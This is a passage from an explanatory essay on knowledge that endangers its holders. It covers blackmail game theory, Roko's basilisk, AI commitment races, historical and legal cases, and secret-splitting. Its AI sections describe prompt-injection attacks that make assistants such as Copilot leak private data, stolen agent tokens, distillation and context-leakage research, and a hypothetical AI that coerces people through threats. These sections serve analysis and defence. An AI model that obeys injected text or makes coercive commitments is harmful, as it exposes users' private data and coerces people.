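Both protections work only if they stop the Baron from making the threat. If he makes it anyway with probability x, she loses 100x on average with either protection, compared with 10 if she pays. She should therefore use one of the protections if x is below one in ten. This comparison understates the expected loss from paying, because it counts only one demand, and a Baron who has been paid once may demand more.

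Being unreachable and refusing to pay have the same payoffs, but they differ in practice. Being unreachable takes no strength of will, so it protects even someone who would pay at once. But it also blocks useful messages, and it fails if the Baron finds one open channel. A Countess who refuses to pay can still read her letters and call the police when a threat arrives, but this policy deters the Baron only if he believes she will refuse.

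Pruss (2015) explains why he might not. An agent can adopt a policy of never paying, but once the threat arrives, it does better to drop the policy. A Baron who expects the Countess to give in will threaten her, and she will then lose 10 if she abandons the policy and pays, or 100 if she keeps to it.

Pruss considers modelling a commitment as a change in what the agent values. In this example, refusal would be the Countess's best choice only if she would lose more than 90 units by breaking the commitment. The law can impose a similar loss from outside, and Schelling notes that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims. A computer program might instead prove its policy by letting others read its code, but this would invite threats if the code showed that the program would pay.

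### The argument known as Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a user called Roko described a threat on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky had founded. No one would need to deliver the threat, because readers could work it out for themselves. It became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the argument runs roughly as follows.

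1. A future AI may become powerful enough to control what happens to humanity, and may act on an idealised version of what people want.
2. Such an AI would do so much good that it would want people to have created it as early as possible.
3. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about risks to humanity's survival but did not give all their spare income to reducing them.
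4. People who foresee the punishment have a reason to give now, so the threat can work before the AI exists.
5. The AI would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, because they would be better able to predict what it would do.

If all this were right, someone who had never met the argument would be safer than someone who understood it.

The fourth step relies on an unusual theory of rational choice. Suppose someone plays the prisoner's dilemma described earlier against an exact copy of themselves. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, recommends defecting, because neither player's choice causes the other's. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends cooperating, because the two copies will choose alike.

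Roko extended this reasoning to agents who live at different times. Suppose Alice knows the exact code of Bob, a program that will run after her death. Unless she leaves Bob money, the code will make him do things she would hate. This gives her a reason to leave him money, although he doesn't exist yet.

Roko argued that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way, as *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out. He did not conclude that people should donate, although many later accounts wrongly present the argument as an attempt to raise money.

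### The reaction on LessWrong

Most LessWrong users who commented rejected the argument. Roko reported that the idea had given one person at Yudkowsky's research institute terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He wrote at the time that such blackmailers could have a motive to act only if people thought about them in enough detail, though he doubted that anyone knew enough to think about them in that much detail.

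The ban made the argument famous. People on other websites took the ban as a sign that LessWrong users believed Roko, and the users could not easily correct them while it lasted. In 2014 an article in the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

Yudkowsky wrote that year that he had never thought Roko's version was correct. He said he had deleted it because some unknown variant might work and because reading about it could not benefit anyone. According to the RationalWiki page *Roko's basilisk*, he also called the deletion "a huge mistake". His 2010 comment fits this account reasonably well, but it treated the danger as serious enough that readers could easily have misunderstood him.

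### Why the argument fails

By the time the AI exists, people have already given their money or kept it. Punishing them would use resources without changing the past, so the AI would have no reason to do it. Yudkowsky calls this the most blatant obstacle, but notes that this argument depends on causal decision theory. An agent that cooperates with its copy for the reasons given above might also carry out a threat after the fact.

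A stronger objection is that the AI would gain from people believing in the punishment, but not from carrying it out. Bob can't fool Alice because she has read his code, but nobody can read the code of an AI that doesn't exist yet. Readers are therefore just as frightened whether or not it will ever punish anyone. Yudkowsky wrote that no one on Earth, including him, knew enough to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

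Readers can also refuse, as the Countess can. If they would ignore the threat, the AI gains nothing by making it. Refusing is easier for them than for her, because a blackmail letter is evidence that a particular person knows a secret and wants money, whereas understanding Roko's argument is no evidence that any AI has made such a commitment or ever will.

One can also imagine many other threateners. RationalWiki compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward outweighs any cost. A familiar objection to the wager is that a different god might punish that belief. Likewise, a future AI might punish people for helping its rival, or for giving in to threats. When the punishments are equally bad, giving money reduces the expected punishment only if an AI that punishes people for not giving is more likely than one that punishes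 them for giving. An AI may have a clearer motive to reward people for helping to create it, but its rivals would have the same motive, and the reader has no way to tell which of them will exist.

Roko's version has few defenders. The remaining case for caution is that nobody has proved every variant fails. The LessWrong wiki says that no one has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, but that no one has shown that agents following theories like Yudkowsky's would give in to it either. RationalWiki reports that Yudkowsky does not consider open discussion of bargains with possible superintelligences provably safe. The lack of proof is a reason for care with new variants, but not evidence that readers of the original are in danger. The reported nightmares were a different kind of harm, since an unsound argument can still frighten people.

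### Commitment races

A threat can also work on an agent that discovers it by studying its opponent. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in and will usually give in to a credible threat itself, so it has a reason to commit before its opponents do.

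In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel in full view of the other wins, for the same reason the blindfolded driver does. "First" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order of events. An agent that works out its opponent's commitment before making its own is in the weaker position.

Refusing to learn about an opponent is also dangerous, because the two sides may make commitments that conflict. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems each commit to punishing bullying severely. They use slightly different formulas for a fair bargain, so a demand that seems reasonable to one counts as bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

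One objection is that intelligent systems would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would be under pressure to commit before they had time to think of better ones. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

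### The reply from updateless decision theory

In updateless decision theory, a policy specifies an action for every possible observation. Under the theory, an agent should choose the policy with the highest expected utility before taking account of any observation, then follow it even if another action looks better once it has made an observation. Wei Dai introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and McAllister (2011) formalizes this version in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*.

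Wei Dai illustrates updatelessness with counterfactual mugging. An accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average. An ordinary agent that sees heads refuses because it has nothing more to gain. The predictor would therefore give it nothing on tails. An updateless agent pays on heads because the policy of paying is worth more on average.

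The same reasoning lets an agent learn about an opponent's commitments without having to give in to them. An updateless Countess would compare policies before any letter arrived. If she thought that fewer than one Baron in ten would make the threat regardless of her policy, she would choose to refuse, and would still refuse after receiving the letter. With a more pessimistic starting belief, she would choose to pay, so the theory doesn't recommend refusing every threat.

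Being updateless also does not end the race to commit first. Two updateless drivers who each start out confident that the other will swerve may both go straight. Kokotajlo notes that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it as soon as possible. Real agents cannot foresee every consequence of a policy, so they have to decide how long to think before committing to one.

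The dispute over whether it is rational to follow an earlier plan arises here too. Schwarz argues that agents who have bound themselves to a plan execute it blindly when the time comes, rather than rationally deciding to follow it. The dispute matters less to someone designing an AI system, who may want the system to resist threats whether or not philosophers call that rational.

Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents would avoid commitment races by making unfair demands unprofitable. Suppose he and another player can share $10, but get nothing if they disagree, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other player insists on $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then average slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so committing earlier would not help them. Yudkowsky would still get $4 most of the time.

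The Countess could use a similar policy. If she paid nine times in ten, a threat would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 to the Baron, so he would do better not to make it. If he made it anyway, she would lose 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 on average, instead of the 100 she would lose by always refusing. The policy deters the Baron only if he knows about it, and only because revealing the affair would hurt him badly. If he lost only 1 unit by revealing it, she would have to refuse more than ten times in eleven to make the threat unprofitable.

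Yudkowsky expects this kind of reasoning to extend to other conflicts, but he has not shown that it does. It also doesn't prevent all losses, since a player who has already committed to demanding $6 will still lose the deal about one time in six. An agent that has not yet found a good policy could work out how it wants to bargain before studying what hostile agents might commit to. That protects it only if it can avoid meeting those agents in the meantime.

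## Knowledge that makes its holder a target

Holding a secret can be dangerous even for someone who never uses it, because other people may act on what they think the holder knows. Bostrom calls this a knowing-too-much hazard and includes several motives in it. An attacker may want to silence the holder or force them to talk, while other people punish or blame the holder simply for knowing. Protection against one motive can be useless against another. For example, publishing a secret removes the reason to silence the holder or extract the secret, but it also proves that the holder knew it, so they can still be punished or blamed.

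### The witnesses to a death in the Kremlin

Bostrom's main example is the death of Nadezhda Alliluyeva, Stalin's second wife, in November 1932. She apparently shot herself after a quarrel with her husband, but the authorities announced that she had died of appendicitis. In Bostrom's account, the people who found the body and knew the real cause were in grave danger. Two doctors who refused to sign the false death certificate were later sentenced to death in an allegedly unrelated trial.

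Bostrom cites the historian Simon Sebag Montefiore. According to his book *Stalin*, the housekeeper found the body that morning and fetched the nanny, and the two of them laid it on the bed. They telephoned Stalin's security chief, Karl Pauker, and Abel Yenukidze, the official in charge of the Kremlin. Yenukidze was the only Soviet leader to see the scene undisturbed, "a knowledge for which he would pay dearly". Vyacheslav Molotov and Kliment Voroshilov arrived minutes later.

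Pauker and Yenukidze were both shot in 1937, but Molotov and Voroshilov outlived Stalin, and the nanny stayed on to look after his daughter. All three knew a great deal, which makes it less likely that Stalin wanted to silence everyone who knew.

The doctors are usually identified as Lev Levin and Dmitry Pletnyov, and Bostrom's version is slightly wrong about them. Both were defendants in the same show trial in March 1938. Levin was shot that month, but Pletnyov was sentenced to 25 years, and the secret police shot him in 1941 along with more than 150 other prisoners. The trial came more than five years after the death, so both men had plenty of time to tell others what they knew. The prosecution also had another reason to put doctors on trial, since it accused them of murdering the writer Maxim Gorky through deliberately bad treatment.

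So many senior officials died in those years that the execution of any one witness proves little. Nikita Khrushchev later said that Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee chosen in 1934, or about 70 per cent. Yenukidze was one of the 139. Even if his knowledge had made his execution certain, he would have been only about 1.4 times as likely to be executed as a typical member, so his death hardly supports the claim that he was killed to silence him.

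Sebag Montefiore makes a similar argument against a broader theory, that Stalin launched the Terror to kill anyone who knew he had once informed for the Tsar's police. Stalin spared some people who had known him in his youth, and killed more than a million who knew nothing about any work for the police. Bostrom also cautions that dangerous knowledge was probably at most one of several causes in any such episode.

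The regime dismissed or arrested Kremlin staff to keep the suicide quiet. Killing a witness can't keep a secret once the witness has told enough people, though it may still frighten others who know something.

### When an attacker tries to extract a secret

An attacker who wants information has the opposite interest and needs the holder alive and talking, at least for a while. Whether an attack is worth making depends on the attacker's belief that the target knows (b), the chance of getting the information from a target who does know it (s), its value to the attacker (V) and the cost of trying (c). A self-interested attacker goes ahead if

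b × s × V > c

Suppose a robber suspects that a man has memorised the passphrase to $100,000 in cryptocurrency. Anyone with the passphrase can move the money, and the robber can check an answer by trying it. Threats would get the passphrase out of someone who knows it 40 per cent of the time, and each attempt costs the robber the equivalent of $10,000, mostly in the risk of prison. If b is the probability the robber assigns to the man knowing the passphrase, an attempt is profitable on average when b × 0.4 × $100,000 exceeds $10,000, so b must be above 0.25.

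The inequality includes the robber's confidence that the man knows the passphrase, but not whether the man actually knows it. If the robber is 60 per cent confident, the attack is worth $24,000 to him before costs, even if the man lost the passphrase years ago. Not knowing it makes the man safer only if it lowers the robber's confidence.

Ignorance can even prolong the attack. A man who knows the passphrase might refuse to reveal it, so one failed attempt doesn't prove to the robber that his victim is ignorant. Suppose each attempt on a man who knows has the same independent 40 per cent chance of success. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the man knows by 0.6, so the robber may make several attempts before he concludes that the man doesn't know.

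| Attempt | Robber's belief that the man knows | Expected value of the attempt before costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | $24,000 |
| 2 | 0.47 | $18,900 |
| 3 | 0.35 | $14,000 |
| 4 | 0.24 | $9,800 |

The robber gives up after three attempts because a fourth isn't worth making. A man who doesn't know the passphrase therefore suffers all three. One who knows it suffers 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 attempts on average, because the robber stops once the man talks, though the man will probably lose his money.

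As in the bargaining games, knowledge gives the man an extra option if the other person's behaviour is fixed. He can end the attack by talking, while an ignorant man would have to stay silent. Learning the passphrase makes an attack more likely only if it makes the robber more confident that the man knows it. For example, if it raises that confidence, b, from 0.1 to 0.6, it turns a safe man into a target.

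Secrecy can attract attackers. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A conspicuous guard or an evasive answer can therefore raise both b and V in the inequality. Better protection also lowers s or raises c, so protecting the knowledge can make an attack more or less likely overall.

The model leaves out attackers who act from anger or misjudge the odds, and it assumes that attackers can recognise a true answer. An interrogator who can't check answers may be satisfied by a lie, or may keep going after hearing the truth.

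### Punishment for knowing

Some people attack others for knowing something, even when the attackers have no use for the information and no secret to protect. Bostrom mentions the Khmer Rouge, who set out to exterminate Cambodia's entire intellectual class, and the witch hunts of early modern Europe. Women reputed to know about the occult or birth control may have been more likely to be accused of witchcraft.

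People can also be persecuted for knowledge they are wrongly believed to have. Knowledge of birth control was real, but no woman accused of casting spells knew any that worked. She could still be killed for her supposed knowledge, but her case falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which requires true information.

### How the law attaches liability to knowledge

Courts also treat people differently according to what they knew. In the United States, a company that infringes a patent owes compensation even if it had never heard of the patent. If it knew about the patent and infringed it deliberately, the judge may increase the damages to as much as three times the original amount.

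Some lawyers have therefore advised engineers not to read other companies' patents. But an engineer who finds a patent early may be able to design around it or buy a licence, which could be much cheaper than $1 million. Knowing about the patent hurts the engineer's company mainly if it goes ahead anyway, perhaps because it wrongly concludes that the patent doesn't cover its product. The advice also undermines a purpose of the patent system, which grants inventors exclusive rights in return for publishing how their inventions work.

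Websites that store other people's material face a similar rule. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't actually know about. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or block access to it. American copyright law has a comparable rule, which also applies this duty to hosts that know of facts making an infringement obvious.

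Such rules can discourage a host from checking what it hosts. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter, because it neither knew nor had reason to know what the newsletter contained. Four years later, a state court treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy had tried to keep its service clean by screening what users wrote.

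Legislators can remove this hazard without hiding any information. In 1996, Congress responded to the Prodigy case with a law that protects online services from most liability for what users post, whether or not they moderate it. Under the narrower Digital Services Act, a host doesn't lose its protection merely because it searches for illegal content in good faith, but it still has to act on what it finds.

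### Why deliberate ignorance often fails in court

People can try to escape liability by avoiding the knowledge that would create it, but the United States Supreme Court limited this defence in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The French company SEB had an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any American patents, without telling him it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and reported no infringement.

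SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing other companies to infringe by selling them the fryers for resale in the United States. The Court held that this kind of liability requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, but that wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if it

1. believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

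Pentalpha met both conditions. Its chief executive knew that SEB's fryer was selling well in America and that products made for foreign markets usually carry no American patent markings. He could give no good reason for withholding information from the lawyer, other than to be able to deny knowledge later.

Deliberate ignorance therefore tends to fail when it would be most useful. People have no reason to avoid learning about a patent unless they suspect it exists, and a suspicion strong enough to make them avoid finding out already meets the first condition. However, the Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence, so a company that never thinks to search for patents isn't wilfully blind.

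An honestly ignorant defendant is in a better position than the man facing the robber. The robber may attack even if there is only a one-in-four chance that his target knows, but the plaintiff in an ordinary American civil case must show that the defendant more likely than not knew or was wilfully blind. A court can also examine how the defendant came to be ignorant.

Legal liability may not be a harm that anyone should prevent. Bostrom notes that information that helps the police arrest a criminal may be good overall but is still a hazard from the criminal's point of view. Triple damages are a hazard to a deliberate copier in much the same way.

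### AI agents that hold credentials and private data

People give AI agents passwords, access tokens (digital keys that let a program into an account) and private files so the agents can work for them. Holding these can make an agent a target for attackers, just as knowing a passphrase can make a person a target for robbers. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use on their websites. They used the tokens to copy records from hundreds of companies' customer databases, then searched the records for more passwords and keys.

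The tokens alone were enough, so the attackers didn't have to fool Drift. Other attacks use prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text it was only meant to read. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's emails and documents. One malicious email could make it send private data to an outsider without the worker clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

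Robbing a person takes effort and is risky, but an attacker can send the same malicious email to a million agents almost for free. Suppose one agent in 100 has access to something worth $100 to the attacker, and the attack works on one in 100 of those, which is close to the success rate that Anthropic reported for browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. Each email is then worth 0.01 × 0.01 × $100, or one cent on average. If each email costs a tenth of a cent to send, a million would cost $1,000 and bring in about $10,000.

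At these prices, the attacker doesn't need a reason to think that a given agent holds a secret. An agent with no access to anything valuable will still receive the email, and may waste time on it or do something else the attacker asks. But it has nothing to leak, so its ignorance still protects its user.

The user and the people described in the files bear most of the loss from a leak. Holding the secret harms the assistant itself only if the attack makes it do its work worse, or if keeping the files private was part of that work. A company that uses the assistant also holds the secret, though, and its own knowledge clearly puts it at risk.

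The response to an attack can stop the system's work altogether. After the thefts, Drift's owner took the chat agent offline while investigating them.

Silencing an AI agent would be much easier than silencing a person in one respect, because nobody would have to be hurt. If an accounting agent found evidence of fraud, a dishonest manager with the right permissions could delete its notes. But the manager would also have to find every backup and every other copy of the agent that had read the notes. The best-known attacks of 2025 and 2026 aimed to extract something rather than silence an agent, so this risk remains mostly hypothetical.

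### Models attacked for their abilities

A model's abilities can also be worth stealing. They depend on its parameters, or weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A competitor without the weights can instead send the model many questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

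Developers publish a leading model's test results to attract customers, so they can do little to make attackers doubt that it is capable. Protection therefore has to come from making theft harder or less valuable. Bostrom suggests that in military technology, a larger lead may cause secrets to leak faster. The same could be true of AI, since a competitor that is far behind gains more from copying the leader.

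Such copying mainly harms the developer, and Bostrom would class it as an intellectual property hazard. The original model normally works as well as before. However, thieves could use the stolen weights to search for inputs that make their copy misbehave, and the same inputs would probably work on the original.

Dangerous knowledge can affect the model's own work more directly. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such safeguards sometimes block legitimate questions, so a model with detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses may be less useful to an honest biologist than its knowledge would allow. This is a harm to the model itself, though perhaps one worth accepting. It resembles punishing people for knowing too much only in its effect, since the developer's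 purpose is to protect others.

### Blame for what an AI system finds

Monitoring an AI system can give its developer knowledge that later attracts blame. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that months earlier it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to the suspect. Its systems had flagged the account for content about violence, and staff had considered contacting the police but decided the case didn't meet the company's threshold for doing so. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation.

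OpenAI would not necessarily have been better off if it had never looked, because critics could have blamed it for failing to monitor its service. Without the flag, the company would also have had no chance to warn the police. The blame fell on the company, not the model, whose ability to do its work was unaffected.

The law is less clear on when a company knows what only its AI system has read. It often treats an employee's knowledge as the employer's, at least when it concerns the employee's job. An AI agent is not an employee, but it may read thousands of complaints that no person at the company sees. If courts counted only what people read, companies could avoid knowledge by having an agent read their complaints instead. Counting everything the agent reads could make a company liable for a single fact in a million pages. The test in *Global-Tech* might cover a company that set up its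 agent to keep bad news from its staff, but not one whose agent missed the important complaint.

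## Need-to-know rules that protect the people and systems holding secrets

Nobody can force a person to reveal something they never knew. Organisations with secrets therefore often follow a need-to-know rule, which gives people only the information their tasks require. Some also divide their secrets into compartments, each open only to those who need it, so even someone with the highest clearance can't see everything.

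The Byzantine Empire used need-to-know rules to protect Greek fire, a burning liquid that its ships sprayed at enemies. It kept knowledge of the recipe separate from knowledge of the spraying equipment. Early in the ninth century, Bulgarian forces captured 36 of the devices and a supply of the liquid, but apparently never managed to use them. The secrecy probably also contributed to the recipe being lost altogether.

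Need-to-know rules exist mainly to protect the secret. They can also protect its holders, because an attacker has less to gain from someone who knows little. But the rules deter only an attacker who knows about them and believes that people follow them.

### Cells and captured agents

Resistance movements often organise themselves in cells, small groups whose members know only one another. Usually only the leader has a contact outside the cell. In a network of 100 people who all know each other, one prisoner who talks can betray 99 others. In cells of five, an ordinary member can betray four people, and a leader can betray five, including the outside contact. But losing the leader can cut a cell off from the rest of the network.

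Organisers also tried to make knowledge go out of date. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent British agents into occupied France during the Second World War, commonly asked agents to stay silent for 48 hours if captured. By then their contacts could have moved house and changed meeting places, making anything the prisoner said much less useful.

Written records can undo these protections. Noor Inayat Khan, an SOE radio operator whom the Germans arrested in Paris in October 1943, seems to have told her interrogators nothing useful. But she had kept copies of her past messages, and the Germans used them to imitate her over the radio. London sent more agents, and the Germans captured them when they landed. The Germans shot her at Dachau in 1944.

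Other rules keep people who hold secrets away from attackers. Before the D-Day landings, the Allies barred people who knew the invasion plans from missions that risked their capture. When German boats attacked a rehearsal off the English coast in April 1944, ten officers who knew the plans went missing. Commanders feared for the invasion until searchers found all ten bodies.

### The lock and the notice

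A shop assistant facing a robber is in a similar position to a captured agent. A time-lock safe opens only after a delay or at set hours, so the robber can't get it open any sooner by threatening the assistant.

The time lock does little to protect the assistant unless the robber knows about it. Suppose a safe holds $2,000, and a robber thinks he has an even chance of getting the assistant to open it. The attempt is worth $1,000 to him on average, so he goes ahead if he puts the cost, mostly the risk of prison, at $300. A time lock he hasn't heard of doesn't change his decision. It saves the $2,000, but the assistant still faces an armed man demanding that he open a safe he can't open. If a notice convinces the robber that the assistant can't open the safe, the attempt is no longer worth the $300 cost.

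The notice keeps the robber away, and it would work equally well on an ordinary safe until somebody tested it. The shop therefore also needs the lock, which keeps the notice true.

Police advice pairs a safe the clerk can't open with a sign saying so. The LAPD's *Robbery Prevention* recommends a sign on the front door reading "Clerk Cannot Open the Time Lock Safe". The City of Phoenix's *Robbery Prevention* suggests a safe that needs two keys or that the clerk can't open alone, with conspicuous notices saying so, including one on the safe. *Florida Statute 812.173* (2025) requires convenience stores to install a drop safe or similar device and to post a notice at the entrance stating that the register holds $50 or less.

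According to Security Magazine, Southland, the company behind the 7-Eleven shops, also concluded that security must not be hidden after former convicts told it that robbers go where the money is. It fitted time-release safes and kept very little cash in its tills.

None of this measures how much the notice adds, because shops tend to introduce safes, signs, cameras and lighting together. In 2011, convenience stores in Dallas and Houston were less likely to follow the rules on signs and visibility than the other local security rules, although a sign costs far less than a safe.

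### Splitting a secret between several people

A safe with two keys can require two people to open it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do the same with a number, such as the key to an encrypted file.

Suppose the secret is 5. The method uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 14 becomes 3. The owner picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Three people each receive one other point on the line as their share.

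| Holder | x | 5 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Any two holders can recover the secret. The first and second see the line go from 8 to 0 in one step, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and the secret, one step back from 8, is 8 − 3 = 5. The first and third see a change of −5 in two steps, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 5.

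One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 8 modulo 11. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 8, 1 with a slope of 7, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. Because the owner chose the slope at random, the share doesn't make any secret more likely than before. To require three holders instead of two, the owner would use a parabola instead of a line.

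Splitting a passphrase into shares protects the secret better than it protects the people who hold the shares. Suppose the earlier robber, who wants $100,000 in cryptocurrency, knows who the holders are and tries each of them at most once, with a 40 per cent chance of success and a cost of $10,000 per attempt. Attacking a single holder of the whole passphrase earns him $30,000 on average. If he needs any two of three shares, he succeeds 35.2 per cent of the time and makes 2.48 attempts on average. He can still expect to earn about $10,400, so the scheme puts three people in danger instead of one.

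Requiring all three shares would cut the robber's chance of success to 6.4 per cent and make the attack unprofitable, but losing a single share would make the secret unrecoverable. Choosing holders who live far apart, or whose identities the robber can't discover, raises his costs without that risk.

### Passwords nobody can recite and votes nobody can check

Another approach leaves the secret with one person, who can use it but can't describe it. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) relied on implicit learning, in which people pick up a pattern without being aware of it. Participants played a computer game in which they pressed keys in time with moving objects, and they got better at a sequence that came up repeatedly. To log in, a person plays again and does better on that sequence than on unfamiliar ones.

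In online tests, participants could still log in some time later, but they couldn't reconstruct the sequence or even recognise short fragments of it. An attacker could still force someone to log in, so the method suits places such as a guarded entrance, where somebody would notice the coercion.

Voting from home is harder to protect, because nobody else is there to notice if someone pressures the voter. *TRIP* (2022) summarises a system proposed by Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson, in which each voter has a real credential, a secret code that authorises a vote, and can also create fake ones. A voter under pressure hands over a fake and votes with the real one later. Votes cast with either kind look the same, and the count removes those cast with fakes without revealing whose they were.

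With fake credentials, the coercer can't tell whether the voter obeyed, even if the voter wants to prove it. This deters coercion and also makes votes hard to sell. The time lock instead deters a robber who knows that the assistant can't comply.

The protection has gaps. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) points out that a coercer could order someone not to register, and a dishonest registration official could report whether that person obeyed. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) raises the concern that voters might mix up their credentials or be unable to create a fake one while someone is threatening them.

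The computation needed to count ballots was another obstacle. In Civitas, a system built on the original proposal, counting ten times as many ballots took about a hundred times as much computation. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) describes a newer system, Athena, in which the computation grows only in proportion to the number of ballots. The paper also reports that the original method of removing ballots may leak information to coercers.

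### Holders with nothing to give

A prisoner who knows nothing can rarely prove it. Interrogators who expect resistance members to feign ignorance will disbelieve a true denial, and may continue longer than they would with a prisoner who talks, as in the earlier robbery.

Prisoners who have no information to give may invent some to stop being tortured. Most experts on interrogation think torture often produces false or misleading information, and an invented name can lead the police to an innocent person. A strict need-to-know rule can therefore serve the organisation while leaving a captured member with no information to trade for their life.

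Convincing fakes can make this worse. A coercer who wants a few hundred votes may give up when he can't check any of them, but a robber who wants one person's fortune may keep going because he suspects that every passphrase he hears opens a decoy account.

Ignorance can also be dangerous when no attacker is involved. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled visiting Oak Ridge, the plant that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs, where the workers didn't know what the material was for. They were storing it in ways that risked a nuclear chain reaction, because nobody had told them that uranium becomes dangerous in much smaller amounts in water than when dry. The army agreed to explain the danger after Feynman said the scientists at Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety.

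### The cost of keeping facts apart

Feynman also remembered a group of young technicians at Los Alamos who did calculations for the bomb without knowing their purpose. They solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them what the work was for, they solved nine in three months. These figures are one man's recollection, and the technicians also improved their methods during that time, though partly because they now understood the goal.

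The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the best-known case of a government failing to combine facts it already had. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a visa for the United States. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put either man on the government's watchlist until late August 2001, and both were on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

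That August, an FBI agent working on al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship USS Cole asked to join the search for al-Mihdhar. A colleague refused because she believed the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations forbade it. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules, which would have allowed the agent to take part. It thought a greater effort might have found the two men, who were using their real names, but that investigators would have needed luck as well as skill. The case is strong evidence that compartments hide useful facts, but weaker evidence that sharing those facts would have prevented the attacks.

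The Commission also blamed incentives. Officials faced no punishment for failing to share information, and nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of classifying too much. It recommended separating the facts in each new intelligence report from the sources and methods behind them, so that more people could use the facts without being able to reveal the source.

Sharing information can also do harm. The 9/11 Commission observed that after the attacks, officials passed on practically every reported threat, however dubious, even to the president. Too many such reports can make the serious warnings hard to notice. In 2010 the army analyst Chelsea Manning copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a widely shared government network, and the State Department responded by cutting the network's access to its cables.

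### Keeping credentials away from the model

For an AI agent, restricting access to a secret matters much more than advertising the restriction, because attackers can easily send malicious emails without first finding out which agents hold secrets. Telling a model to keep a secret is weak protection. *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes that developers often write the boundary as prose in a prompt, and that the model receives everything, including the secret, as text. Software can enforce the boundary by removing the secret from what the model can see. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested models that refused to state secret numbers, but the researchers could often work out short ones from the models' answers to harmless requests. Models tended to avoid the protected value, which helped reveal it. With one model, a longer instruction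 to protect the secret made it easier to work out.

Many tasks require a password or access token, but the model doesn't have to handle it. Anthropic originally kept its agents' tokens in the same place where it ran the code they wrote, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to look for them. In its newer design, the tokens for outside services stay in a separate vault. When the agent needs a service, it asks a go-between program, which fetches the token and makes the request. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a similar arrangement and warns that copying a stored secret into the agent's environment exposes it again. For some coding agents, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes making secrets available during setup and removing them before the agent starts.

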